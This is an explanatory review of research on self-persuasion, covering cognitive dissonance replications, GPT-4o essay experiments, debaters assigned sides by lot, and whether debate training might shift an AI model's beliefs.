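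The new study recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of them read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees, already had enough arguments against it, and wanted only arguments in favor. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which they believed would go to the committee. Some wrote under high choice and others under low choice. Another group, also under high choice, wrote a neutral essay proposing other topics for future committees to look into. In 37 laboratories the students had rated the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's opinion had changed.

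The table shows average support, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and the average feeling of conflict, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | For the policy, high choice | For the policy, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support before writing | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
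| Average change | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The choice instruction made students feel freer but did not make them change their views more. After the essay, the high-choice and low-choice groups differed by d = −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). This interval excludes effects close to the size the meta-analyses had suggested. High-choice students who argued for the policy supported it more afterwards than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26, 95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). Measured as change from the earlier rating, the effect of choice was 0.02 and the effect of essay type was 0.31.

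Earlier studies had often dropped participants who defied the instructions, for instance by arguing against the policy. Vaidis and colleagues kept such students in the main analysis, because people with the strongest opinions are most likely to defy the instructions and least likely to change their minds. When the researchers excluded these students, they again found an effect of the essay but no effect of choice. The effects also did not vary significantly between laboratories.

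Writers of the neutral essay also became somewhat more favorable, and arguing for higher fees added only about half a point to that on a nine-point scale. On average, the students still strongly opposed the increase. They gave their ratings directly after writing, so the experiment doesn't show how long the shift lasted or whether they had changed their minds or only wanted to sound consistent.

### What the result does to the three explanations

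The usual versions of dissonance and self-perception both predict a larger shift under high choice. Instead, the two groups who argued for the policy shifted equally and the writers of the neutral essay shifted less, as biased scanning predicts.

But in another version of dissonance theory, choice isn't essential and any conflict between belief and action is enough. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers considers the shift after arguing for higher fees important because it tends to support this core idea. The people who wrote the neutral essay, though, didn't contradict themselves or spend five minutes thinking up reasons for higher fees, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

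Students who argued for the policy, whether under low or high choice, reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote the neutral essay. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no discomfort. However, people can feel uncomfortable while changing their minds for a reason other than the discomfort.

In the high-choice group that argued for the policy, students who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up less favorable to it. If discomfort caused the change, one might also expect the most uncomfortable students to have moved furthest toward the policy. When the researchers controlled for these feelings, the gap between the two kinds of essay grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 or 0.63, depending on which feeling they used, but it should have shrunk if discomfort had produced it.

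This result does not decisively rule out dissonance. Students answered the question about fees before the questions about their feelings, so those who had already relieved their discomfort by changing their attitude may have remembered less of it. Students who strongly opposed the increase might also have felt the most discomfort and changed their attitude least, which would hide any effect of discomfort on the others.

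### Was the low-choice group really unfree?

Several psychologists objected to the replication, and Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered them in *When Replication Fails*. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice group's average rating of their freedom to decline was 4.44, near the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why the two groups changed equally. Low-choice participants had felt less free in the earlier studies that Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones examined.

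Sleegers and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger set of 61 studies and agreed that their low-choice group had felt freer than most. Yet in nine studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. Psychologists also disagree about whether attitude change should rise gradually with freedom or appear only above some threshold. If it rises gradually, the replication should have found at least a small difference in attitude change, because its two groups were two points apart in how free they felt. A threshold could explain the result only if the low-choice group already felt free enough to be above it.

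Pauer, Linne and Erb looked at individual students instead of group averages. Among those who argued for the policy, students who felt freer changed their views more, as the theory predicts. They suggested that modern consent forms, and everyday habits such as accepting browser cookies, may make people feel free whatever an experimenter tells them. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the link between feeling free and changing views is a correlation found after the fact. A student who strongly opposes higher fees might feel less free when asked to defend them and also change less, without either causing the other. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

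Other defenders of the paradigm blamed the length of the essay or the pandemic, during which most laboratories ran the study. Sleegers and colleagues doubt that anyone would have raised these points if the replication had succeeded. They make a stronger argument by listing about a hundred earlier experiments. None had a preregistered analysis plan or more than 70 participants per group, compared with an average of 1,274 in the replication. Experiments with ten or twenty people per group can easily miss a real effect, and the effects that do reach significance tend to look much larger than they are.

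Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* draws on studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and religious groups whose prophecies failed, and concludes that coerced or costly participation does not generally lead people to justify it. These studies count against the idea that people adjust their attitudes to match whatever they have done, but they have little bearing on biased scanning, because a conscript, for example, doesn't have to argue for the war.

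None of this makes the old evidence that choice matters convincing again, although if the objection about the low-choice group is right, stricter orders might produce a weaker effect. The evidence still supports a small shift after arguing for a position, but the cause is unsettled.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the essay task. The model wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. For comparison, it also wrote essays about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

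The researchers told GPT-4o that an unrelated task was starting, and that it should not rely on the essay but give its true perceptions, based on its knowledge of Putin and the world. They then asked it to rate Putin's overall leadership, effect on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. They combined the four ratings into one standardized score, where 0 is the average across all the runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

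In a first study of 150 runs, the ratings averaged 1.04 after an essay for Putin, 0.00 after an essay on the normal distribution and −1.03 after an essay against him. All the prompts in this study offered GPT-4o a nominal choice of essay. A second study of 900 runs varied whether GPT-4o had this choice. In the choice condition, the prompt said that GPT-4o could freely choose which essay to write, but that the researchers already had more essays of one kind and the other kind would help them more. This wording comes from experiments on people. In the no-choice condition, the prompt instructed GPT-4o to write one of the essays.

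| Essay | Average rating, no choice | Average rating, choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against, as d | 3.23 | 4.18 |

The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both conditions, and moved further when the prompt offered a choice. Choice seems to have strengthened the effects of essays for and against Putin about equally, although its unadjusted effect was larger for essays in favor of him (d = 0.98) than for essays against him (d = 0.25). The choice wording also raised the ratings by 0.105 after the essay on statistics. After subtracting this general rise, choice moved the ratings up by 0.29 after an essay for Putin and down by 0.27 after an essay against him.

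Even so, most of the shift did not depend on choice. The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 standardized points when the prompt demanded the essay, about three quarters of the 2.32-point gap when GPT-4o was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that the shift without choice may have an explanation unrelated to human psychology, which is that favorable words about Putin earlier in a conversation make further favorable words more likely. They call this a context window effect, after the text that a model can take into account at one time.

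They thought such an effect should be the same whether or not the prompt offered a choice, so they looked for another explanation of the remaining quarter. GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and the better arguments might have moved its ratings more. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Taking these ratings into account hardly reduced the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o has functional counterparts to the human drive for consistency and sense of self. They added that this is probably a kind of mimicry and doesn't imply consciousness.

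The effect size (d) is 4.18 for GPT-4o and 0.26 in the human replication. This roughly 16-fold difference doesn't show that GPT-4o is 16 times as easy to sway, because d divides the difference between group averages by the variation within groups. That variation is much smaller among repeated answers from a single model than among people in 19 countries. A setting that made GPT-4o's answers more repetitive would raise d even if the averages stayed the same.

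The researchers also discarded and reran the rare conversations in which GPT-4o refused part of the task. The older human studies did something similar, and Vaidis and colleagues criticized them for removing the participants least likely to change. Discarding so few conversations probably made little difference here, but it could matter more in a study of debaters if a model refuses mainly to defend answers it is confident are false.

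### Does GPT-4o have to write the essay itself?

A person who argues against her own view may feel that she has contradicted herself. Reading somebody else's essay wouldn't have this effect, though it might still persuade her. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) used this difference in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study on Putin, but GPT-4o wrote the essay in only some runs. In the others, the user's message supplied it.

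The ratings moved toward the essay's position in either case. This happened in the ordinary chat window, through the API, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message with labels showing who had supposedly written each part. GPT-4o did not have to write the essay for its ratings to change.

Cummins and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds to treating "the context window" and "something like a self" as rival hypotheses. Everything a language model does in a conversation depends on the text in its context window, including the words that offer a choice. They see no evidence that offering a choice is anything more than a small change in wording, and such changes can greatly alter a model's output.

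The objection's logic is right, since there was never a good reason to expect an effect of context to be unaffected by part of that context. But the new experiments support a narrower conclusion. They repeat the study in which every prompt offered a choice, so they don't compare choice with no choice. They show that the basic shift doesn't require a sense of having written something, but they don't explain the extra quarter. They also find a shift with both kinds of author, which doesn't establish that the two shifts are equally large.

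In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated GPT-4o as if it were human, since they had described its behavior as mimicry. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. If GPT-4o does respond more strongly to essays it wrote itself, it would resemble people more closely, but that would not show what causes the resemblance. Models may well treat text labeled as the assistant's differently from text labeled as the user's, because their training treats the two differently.

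### Imitating people, or what people have written about them

GPT-4o showed the choice effect that textbooks report, but 4,898 students did not. If the model had acquired a drive that works as it does in people, its behavior should resemble what people do in careful tests. Instead, it more closely resembles what psychologists have written about people, as one would expect if GPT-4o had learned the effect from text.

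Lehr finds this hard to believe. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) quotes him as saying that dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way biases about groups are. But language does contain descriptions of dissonance. Vaidis and colleagues note that most psychology textbooks discuss the theory, and accounts of its experiments usually report that people's views change more when they freely choose to write an essay. A model trained on those books could have learned both this result and the wording of the instructions, which the researchers borrowed from the same literature.

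GPT-4o may not have needed textbooks to learn this pattern. In ordinary writing, a person who volunteers to praise a politician usually likes him, while a person who praises him on orders may not. A model that predicts how such a text continues should therefore predict a warmer opinion after a voluntary essay. Bem's observers made the same inference about the student paid $1. They predicted the pattern from only a description of what he did and why, without sharing his feelings. GPT-4o may be treating the conversation as that kind of description and predicting what the essay's writer thinks.

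The mismatch with the human replication may not prove imitation, for two reasons. First, the no-choice prompt ordered GPT-4o to write the essay, whereas students in the low-choice condition still felt moderately free. If Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones are right, people under stricter orders would change their attitudes less, and the two results would no longer conflict. Second, the essay topics had different stakes, since students have to pay higher fees but a higher opinion of Putin would not harm GPT-4o.

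An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could give GPT-4o an essay by a third person, describe it as written voluntarily or on orders, and ask the model to estimate the writer's opinion. They could then compare the effect of choice on these estimates with its effect on the model's own ratings. If the two effects matched across many topics, including invented ones that no textbook covers, predicting the writer's opinion would be enough to explain the result. If the effect appeared only with wording from published experiments, GPT-4o would more likely be reproducing the literature. Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but not whether the writer had a choice, so their results can't separate these explanations.

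### What carries over to training

Writing the essays did not change GPT-4o's weights. Lehr and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory and the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models, and each run began without the essays from earlier runs. They therefore measured an in-context effect, whereas the only lasting effect of debate training is a change in the weights.

A model could therefore show one effect without the other. It might rate Putin highly right after praising him but give its usual rating in a new conversation, even after training on thousands of such essays, if they covered both sides equally. Its rating might also stay the same after it wrote an essay, yet drift slowly under training on essays for one side. The in-context shift would enter the weights if developers trained the model on the ratings it gave after its essays. Arnesen and colleagues never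 trained their debaters on plain answers that followed a debate.

GPT-4o rated Putin more highly after writing an essay in his favor, even though it was instructed to give its true perceptions. It may have come to represent him as a better leader for the length of the conversation, or it may have kept answering as the essay's author would instead of candidly. We can't tell which from the ratings, because they come from the model's output alone.

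The human replication matters more for debate training than the GPT-4o study, even though it involved no AI. One argument against any transfer from people to models is that belief change in people depends on discomfort, which a gradient step lacks. That argument was stronger when the evidence seemed to show that people change mainly if they have chosen to argue and have no excuse for it. The replication found that students shifted just as much without the extra choice, and those who felt more discomfort did not shift further. If people can shift by accumulating one-sided arguments, a model's lack of discomfort is a weaker reason to expect that it won't shift.

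The possible role of dissonance is still some reason to doubt that models will shift as people did. The students who argued for higher fees felt conflicted whether or not they had a choice, so dissonance may have contributed to their half-point shift. And weakening an argument against a shift in models doesn't show that there will be one. Biased scanning also requires a person to recall the arguments she produced when she forms her opinion. A model that answers a plain question in one word may not draw on its debate speeches at all, while a model that reasons at length before answering might repeat their arguments in its reasoning.

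A debater with an assigned side most resembles the students in the low-choice group, whom the experimenter told what to argue. The textbook theory predicted that these students would change their views little, because they could blame the instruction. Their views moved by 0.97 points, compared with 1.00 for the students who had agreed to write.

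## Tournament debaters who are assigned a side by lot

Students in the essay experiments wrote for a few minutes to a committee they never met. Tournament debaters face opponents and judges and want to win, which makes them more like AI debaters than the students were. They also can't choose their sides, because the organizers draw lots. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions for *Self-Persuasion* (2021), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2022.

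Two of the competitions took place in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and two took place online in 2020 and 2021. The average debater was 21 years old and had debated for more than two years. In each round, two teams of two spoke for a motion and two against it. The debaters heard the motion, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour. Experienced adjudicators scored the speakers and ranked the teams. The tournaments covered 19 motions.

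Assigning sides by lot makes the results easier to interpret. Chance alone decides who argues for a motion, so if the two sides disagree more after the draw than before it, the draw must have caused the increase. The debaters also know that their side is no evidence of the merits of the case, whereas participants in a laboratory might suppose that the experimenter gave them a side because it was the right one.

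Each debater argued only one side of each motion, so a tournament resembles debate training in which the developer uses each question only once. It can't show whether also arguing the other side would cancel the effect.

### Three questions about free movement

Schwardmann and colleagues measured in three ways what debaters thought of motions such as "This House regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement".

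To measure factual beliefs, the researchers asked debaters to estimate the probability that a statement was true. One statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. If true, this would help the side that regrets free movement. When a statement helped the side opposing the motion, the researchers subtracted the answer from 100, so a higher number always means a belief more favorable to the motion.

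The measure of confidence was each debater's estimate of the probability that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms. Excluding the debater's own room kept their opinion of themselves as speakers separate from their opinion of the case.

For the charity question, debaters divided money between ACT4FreeMovement, which campaigns for free movement, and a charity unrelated to the motion. They had nine options, ranging from €5 for each charity to €7 for one and nothing for the other.

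The researchers paid for accuracy on the first two questions. If r is the reported percentage, and R is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the chance of winning a cash prize is:

w = 1 − (R − r/100)²

A debater is most likely to win if she reports what she believes. If she thinks a statement is 63 percent likely and reports 63 percent, her chance of winning is 76.7 percent, compared with 69.9 percent if she reports 89 percent.

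Debaters answered these questions after preparing but before anyone spoke, and again after the debate. They had also answered factual questions at the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions. Each survey used different factual statements, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

### The gap opens before anyone speaks

At the start of the tournament, the debaters who would later argue for and against the motions had almost identical factual beliefs, averaging 50.2 and 50.1. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs had diverged. The table gives the gap between the two sides, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate about twice its standard error is statistically significant by the usual criterion.

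| Gap between the sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (points out of 100) | 7.15 (1.06) | 5.06 (1.26) |
| Confidence, all tournaments (points out of 100) | 5.92 (0.97) | not asked |
| Confidence, online tournaments only | 6.94 (1.28) | 7.94 (1.30) |
| Charity (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.097 (0.097) | 0.200 (0.095) |

The gaps between the two sides before the debate were 0.26 standard deviations for facts, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for charity. The essay replication in 39 laboratories also found an effect of 0.26, but it compared essays for a policy with neutral essays. The tournament figure is the gap between people arguing for a motion and people arguing against it. Because the two sides moved in opposite directions, a typical debater moved only about half that far.

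The evidence is strong for facts and confidence, where the gaps are about six times their standard errors, but weak for charity. Before the debate, the charity gap was 0.28 steps and statistically significant in the two in-person tournaments, but −0.02 online. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed this question, which was the last and most complicated. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

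The debaters had not yet given a speech, so the gap doesn't depend on defending their side in public. If self-perception explains it, they would have to have inferred their beliefs from their preparation alone. Dissonance could still arise if debaters disliked what they were about to say, although knowing that their side was assigned by lot could reduce it.

The effects are small by laboratory standards. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier studies, in which people negotiated wages, argued mock lawsuits, sold financial advice or tried to convince others of their own ability. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations in those studies and 0.18 across the three tournament outcomes, or 21 percent as large. Without the charity question, it would be about 28 percent. The laboratory average may be too high, because journals prefer large effects and experimenters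 may choose topics that divide people. When other researchers repeated one of the seven studies, they found effects about half as large.

The effect also varied widely between motions. The gap in factual beliefs was 0.83 standard deviations for a motion supporting the use of private military companies against terrorism, 0.45 for the motion on free movement, and −0.28, the opposite of self-persuasion, for a motion about seizing unoccupied homes. For the free movement motion, the gap in confidence was only 0.09. Estimates for single motions are imprecise, but the differences in factual beliefs are too large to be chance alone. A study that used only one motion could have found a large effect or none.

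### An hour of opposing arguments

Debaters on opposite sides did not clearly agree more after hearing the same arguments for an hour. The gap in their factual beliefs shrank by 2.2 points and the gap in their confidence grew by 1.1, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers had a 79 percent chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so they could have missed a smaller change.

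At the online tournaments, the number of arguments debaters could name for the opposing side rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 after it, which suggests they were listening to each other. Their own side's share of all the arguments they named fell from 57.0 to 54.5 percent. The debate also seems to have weakened the influence of politics. Before it, the factual beliefs of debaters whose politics matched a motion favored it by 4.6 points more than other debaters' beliefs did. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points and no longer significant. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences faded because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, while the debate kept reinforcing the assigned side. They did not vary how long people argued, so this explanation remains a guess.

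On the second day of the online tournaments, the debaters answered the factual questions from the first survey again. The sides still differed by 4.1 points (standard error 1.4), even though everyone had debated at least one unrelated motion in between. People who wanted to be consistent with their first answers would have reduced this gap, so the remaining difference is fairly good evidence that the shift lasted overnight.

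### Did the debaters believe their answers?

Payment and fresh questions make these answers better evidence of belief than an unpaid rating. Still, a debater could have kept favoring the assigned side in the survey and lost little money. Under the payment rule, an answer that differs from the debater's belief lowers the chance of winning by the square of the difference. A difference of 7 points lowers it by 0.07², or about half a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that is an expected loss of about 25 cents, and only if the researchers draw that question for payment.

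At the online tournaments, they randomly set the prize at either €5 or €50. The factual gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0, but not significantly. The result for facts is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the larger prize having cut the gap by about 5 points. The larger prize clearly did not eliminate self-persuasion. But it added so little to what debaters stood to lose by shading an answer that the result can't rule out some insincere answers.

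Other evidence favors a real change of belief. About 19 percent of those who guessed at the purpose of the research came close, and excluding them barely changed the results. Debaters who didn't want to admit defeat would also have had little reason to name more arguments for their opponents after the debate.

The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters, but the gap in confidence was not. Debaters with less experience than the median had a factual gap of 10.0 points, compared with 4.1 among the others. The confidence gaps were 5.8 and 6.2, respectively. Debaters with more past successes showed the same pattern. Practice may teach people to distrust convenient statistics, but the researchers could not assign experience at random, so the difference may also arise because debaters who persuade themselves easily are more likely to quit.

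### What 15 minutes of preparation does

The debaters also reported how many good arguments they had found for each side. On average, they found almost one more for their own side than for the other, and about half an argument more if they counted only the very strong ones. The theory of biased scanning predicts this imbalance.

Schwardmann and colleagues then estimated how much of each gap came from the imbalance. They measured how much the assigned side changed the share of arguments that favored the motion, and how much beliefs varied with that share among debaters on the same side. The product of the two is their estimate.

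For confidence, that part was 2.6 points, or 44 percent of the gap, with a standard error of 0.56. For facts it was 1.0 point, or 14 percent, with a standard error of 0.65, so it may have been zero. For charity it was 58 percent, but the effect being explained was not significant. There is therefore good evidence that biased preparation partly causes overconfidence in the case, but little evidence that it causes the factual errors.

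Even the figure for confidence depends on an assumption that drawing lots can't guarantee, because the researchers randomized the sides but not the number of arguments each person found. A debater who quickly warms to her side may find more arguments for it as a result. The calculation would then wrongly attribute her change of view to those arguments. Among debaters on the same side, the correlation between the share of arguments and factual beliefs was only 0.06. The researchers take this as evidence that no hidden cause links the two, but one would also expect a weak correlation if the arguments had little effect on factual beliefs.

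Finding more arguments for one side need not change a debater's mind, because she knows she spent 15 minutes looking for them and could allow for that when she judges the motion. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that debaters don't allow for it enough, though they infer this from the result and did not test it separately. Lack of awareness of the bias doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers asked adjudicators at the online tournaments, who know debating from experience, to predict each side's answers. The adjudicators expected a factual gap of 10.5 points when the actual gap was 7.8, and a confidence gap of 7.7 when it was 7.2. The question asked about the two sides separately, which may have hinted that their answers differed.

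### One-sided arguments in a prompt

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five language models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, by putting one-sided arguments in their prompts. The test used 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven short arguments for the same answer.

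Llama 3.3 70B gave the favored answer to 10 percent of the yes-or-no questions without the arguments and 43 percent with them, whether the prompt listed the arguments as plain text or told the model it had already accepted each one. For gpt-oss-120b, the plain list raised the share from 13 to 60 percent, but telling the model it had accepted the arguments raised it only to 17 percent. When the question asked the models to agree or disagree in the first person, telling them they had accepted the arguments usually worked better than the plain list. So the arguments can shift a model's answers without a record of its having agreed to them, though such a record can strengthen the effect under some wordings.

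Arguments borrowed from other questions worked less well. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the models responded to the content of the arguments and were not simply agreeing with the user. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because a model trying to please the user would also respond more to relevant arguments, which reveal the answer the user wants. In most settings, a majority of the questions still did not get the favored answer.

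These are in-context effects, but they could still matter after a model is trained to argue one side. If the model repeats arguments from its speeches while reasoning about a plain question, it adds a one-sided list to its own context, and that list could steer its answer as the researcher's list did. Cisneros-Velarde did not train any model, so whether a trained model would repeat its arguments this way is untested.

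### Arguing what one believes

Tournament debaters scored slightly higher when their beliefs fit their side. For each standard deviation of better fit at the start of the tournament, the adjudicators' score rose by 0.028, with a standard error of 0.017. Because debaters were assigned sides by lot, they could not have produced this result by choosing the sides they were good at. But the estimate is small and not statistically significant by the usual standard. Beliefs measured just before the debate gave similar figures, but these are harder to interpret because good preparation might raise both a debater's confidence and her score.

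Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for the same advantage in o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given on their own.

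The opinions of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may explain part of this advantage. When both debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and on average chose the same answer in 84.5 percent of them, regardless of which debater defended it. Many questions resemble one about whether a judge should accept a bribe. If the debaters and Claude 3.5 Haiku all oppose bribery, each debater will win more often when it argues against the bribe, even if its arguments are no better.

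A second test fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. GPT-5 usually rated the argument against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. They suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt that the comparison carries over to models. The test gives no sign that models argue badly for views they reject, but it doesn't prove that conviction is useless, because GPT-5 saw single arguments outside the debate and may have its own biases.

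### Could a reward for winning favor conviction?

Some psychologists think people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A speaker who believes her case has no doubts to hide, so she shows fewer signs of nervousness. If conviction also helped AI debaters win, debate training might select for it.

Training can favor conviction only if the model's conviction varies between speeches for the same side of the same question, and the model wins more often when it is more convinced. Both studies looked for an advantage in defending a view one holds rather than a view one rejects. That advantage would not be enough, because it cancels out when rewards are based on comparisons between speeches for the same side.

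A simplified update shows why. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of a speech by exp(ηR), where R is the judge's reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let c measure how convinced the model is when it writes the speech. For a given question q and assigned side s, the average of c then changes by approximately:

Δ E[c] ≈ η Cov(c, R | q, s)

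The covariance is positive if the more convinced speeches receive higher rewards. Suppose a model reasons before each speech for "money" and concludes in half of its attempts that money really is the motive. If those speeches leave the judge 60 percent confident and the others leave it 50 percent confident, the covariance is 0.025. With η = 1, the share of convinced attempts rises from 50 to about 52.5 percent. But if the model concludes every time that the family are missionaries, c never varies, so the covariance is zero and selection by reward cannot change c. This may often happen with a capable model that has read the whole story.

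For training to favor conviction, conviction must also help in a way that the model can't imitate. A person may struggle to hide doubt in her voice and face, but a written speech has neither. Doubt can still show in hedged wording or a weak quotation, but training can remove both without changing what the model believes. If a convinced speech and an imitation persuade the judge equally well, they earn the same reward, so the model may learn only to sound certain.

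Even real conviction during a speech might not carry over to a plain question, depending again on K, the similarity between the speech prompt and the question. In people, part of the shift remained the next day, but they could remember the arguments they had prepared.

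## Whether the effect needs a memory of having argued

A student who argued for free buses can remember her speech a week later, but training changes a model's weights without leaving it any memory of having argued. This difference is an objection to applying the human findings to models only if people change their beliefs because they remember arguing and draw conclusions from it. Psychologists can test this by checking whether people who forget that they argued still change their beliefs. If arguing can slant people's impressions even when they don't remember doing it, the objection is weaker, because changed weights could have a similar effect.

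### Remembering the description instead of the facts

In Higgins and Rholes (1978), participants read about a man whose behavior could look good or bad, then described him to somebody who supposedly liked or disliked him. They wrote kinder descriptions for a listener who liked him. When they later tried to recall the original text, their memories were slanted the same way as their descriptions, even two weeks later. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. The effect disappeared when participants expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to produce it.

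Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, repeated the procedure with 65 students in Cologne. The students read six ambiguous passages about "Michael", in which he could seem, for example, either adventurous or reckless. They then described him, without using his name, for a listener called Armin, who would try to pick him out from a group. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told each student either that Armin had identified Michael or that he had not. The students then wrote down the original passages as exactly as they could. Two raters who didn't know which group a student was in scored every text from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

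| | Armin likes Michael | Armin dislikes Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Description written for Armin | +1.00 | −0.86 |
| Recall, after Armin identified Michael | +0.84 | −0.63 |
| Recall, after Armin failed to identify him | +0.16 | 0.00 |

After a success, the students' memories differed by 1.23 standard deviations depending on what Armin supposedly thought. After a failure, the memories did not differ reliably, even though these students had also slanted their descriptions. So writing a slanted description isn't enough to slant the memory.

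Echterhoff and colleagues think people adopt their own description when they believe they share a view of the matter with the listener, and that a failure undermines this belief. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that failure may act as a punishment and make people less likely to repeat what they wrote. In a second experiment, they gave no such feedback and varied whether the listener belonged to the students' own group. The students' memories followed their descriptions only when the listener belonged to their group, and their trust in his judgment of other people accounted for the difference. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, report a similar limit for larger audiences, with speakers adapting their messages when they saw the audience as a group and trusted its judgment.

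The punishment explanation fits the human results less well, but it matches debate training more closely because that training makes low-scoring speeches less probable. The loss has no term for whether the model trusts the judge. So distrust of an audience may protect people from being influenced by their own slanted descriptions without protecting an AI debater.

The students differed from debaters in two relevant ways. They had no opinion of Michael before they heard Armin's, whereas a capable model that has read the story already has a view of the family. They also adapted their descriptions without being told to. Echterhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Todorov (2002), who told some participants to suit the description to the audience. Those participants' later impressions of the man showed no bias, but their memories of the text still did. If debaters behave similarly, asking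 the model directly about the family's motive might not reveal a change that would show up when it retells the events from what it has learned.

These experiments don't establish whether saying-is-believing requires people to remember writing the description. The failure result suggests that remembering can also reduce the effect, because the students had to connect Armin's failure with the description they had written ten minutes earlier. Someone who had forgotten writing it might have kept the slant.

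### Art prints and amnesia

The most direct test would be to have people with amnesia argue for a position and then measure their opinion of it. The best-known studies of amnesia and attitude change used choices instead. After people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call the sum of these two changes the spread, and have usually explained it by dissonance.

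In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested 12 patients with amnesia who could barely form new conscious memories. The patients ranked 15 art prints, then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair contained their 4th and 10th favorites, and the other contained their 6th and 12th. After a few minutes of naming cities, they ranked all the prints again.

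The patients' spread was 2.33 places, not significantly different from the 1.98 places for 12 people of similar age without amnesia. But when the patients correctly recognized a print from the choice, they were right about whether they had chosen or rejected it 44 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The comparison group was right 91 percent of the time. In that group, people who recognized fewer of the prints had shifted more (r = −0.63).

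In a second experiment with 32 students, Lieberman and colleagues had half of them count musical tones while choosing and ranking again. These students recognized 35 percent of the prints from the choice, compared with 67 percent for the others, but their spread was almost identical (1.35 and 1.32 places). They concluded that a choice can change attitudes fairly automatically, without a conscious memory of it. They noted that the patients might have changed their minds at the moment of choosing, while they still knew what they were doing. Even so, the change outlasted the memory, which should not happen if the objection were right.

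### Spread without a change of preference

The spread is doubtful evidence because, as Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), it can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each rate two prints 5 out of 10. Half of them really like the first print at 6 and the second at 4, the other half feel the reverse, and their ratings are equal only because people rate imprecisely. Everyone then chooses the print they really prefer. Their second ratings contain errors too, but these average out, so the chosen print's average rating rises to 6 and the rejected one's falls to 4. The spread is 2 points, even though the choice only revealed which print each person already preferred.

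Patients with amnesia also choose what they like, so they would produce this spread whether or not they remembered choosing. Lieberman and colleagues found a spread close to zero in a comparison set of prints that were not part of any choice. But this doesn't solve the problem, because no choice had sorted those prints into preferred and less preferred ones.

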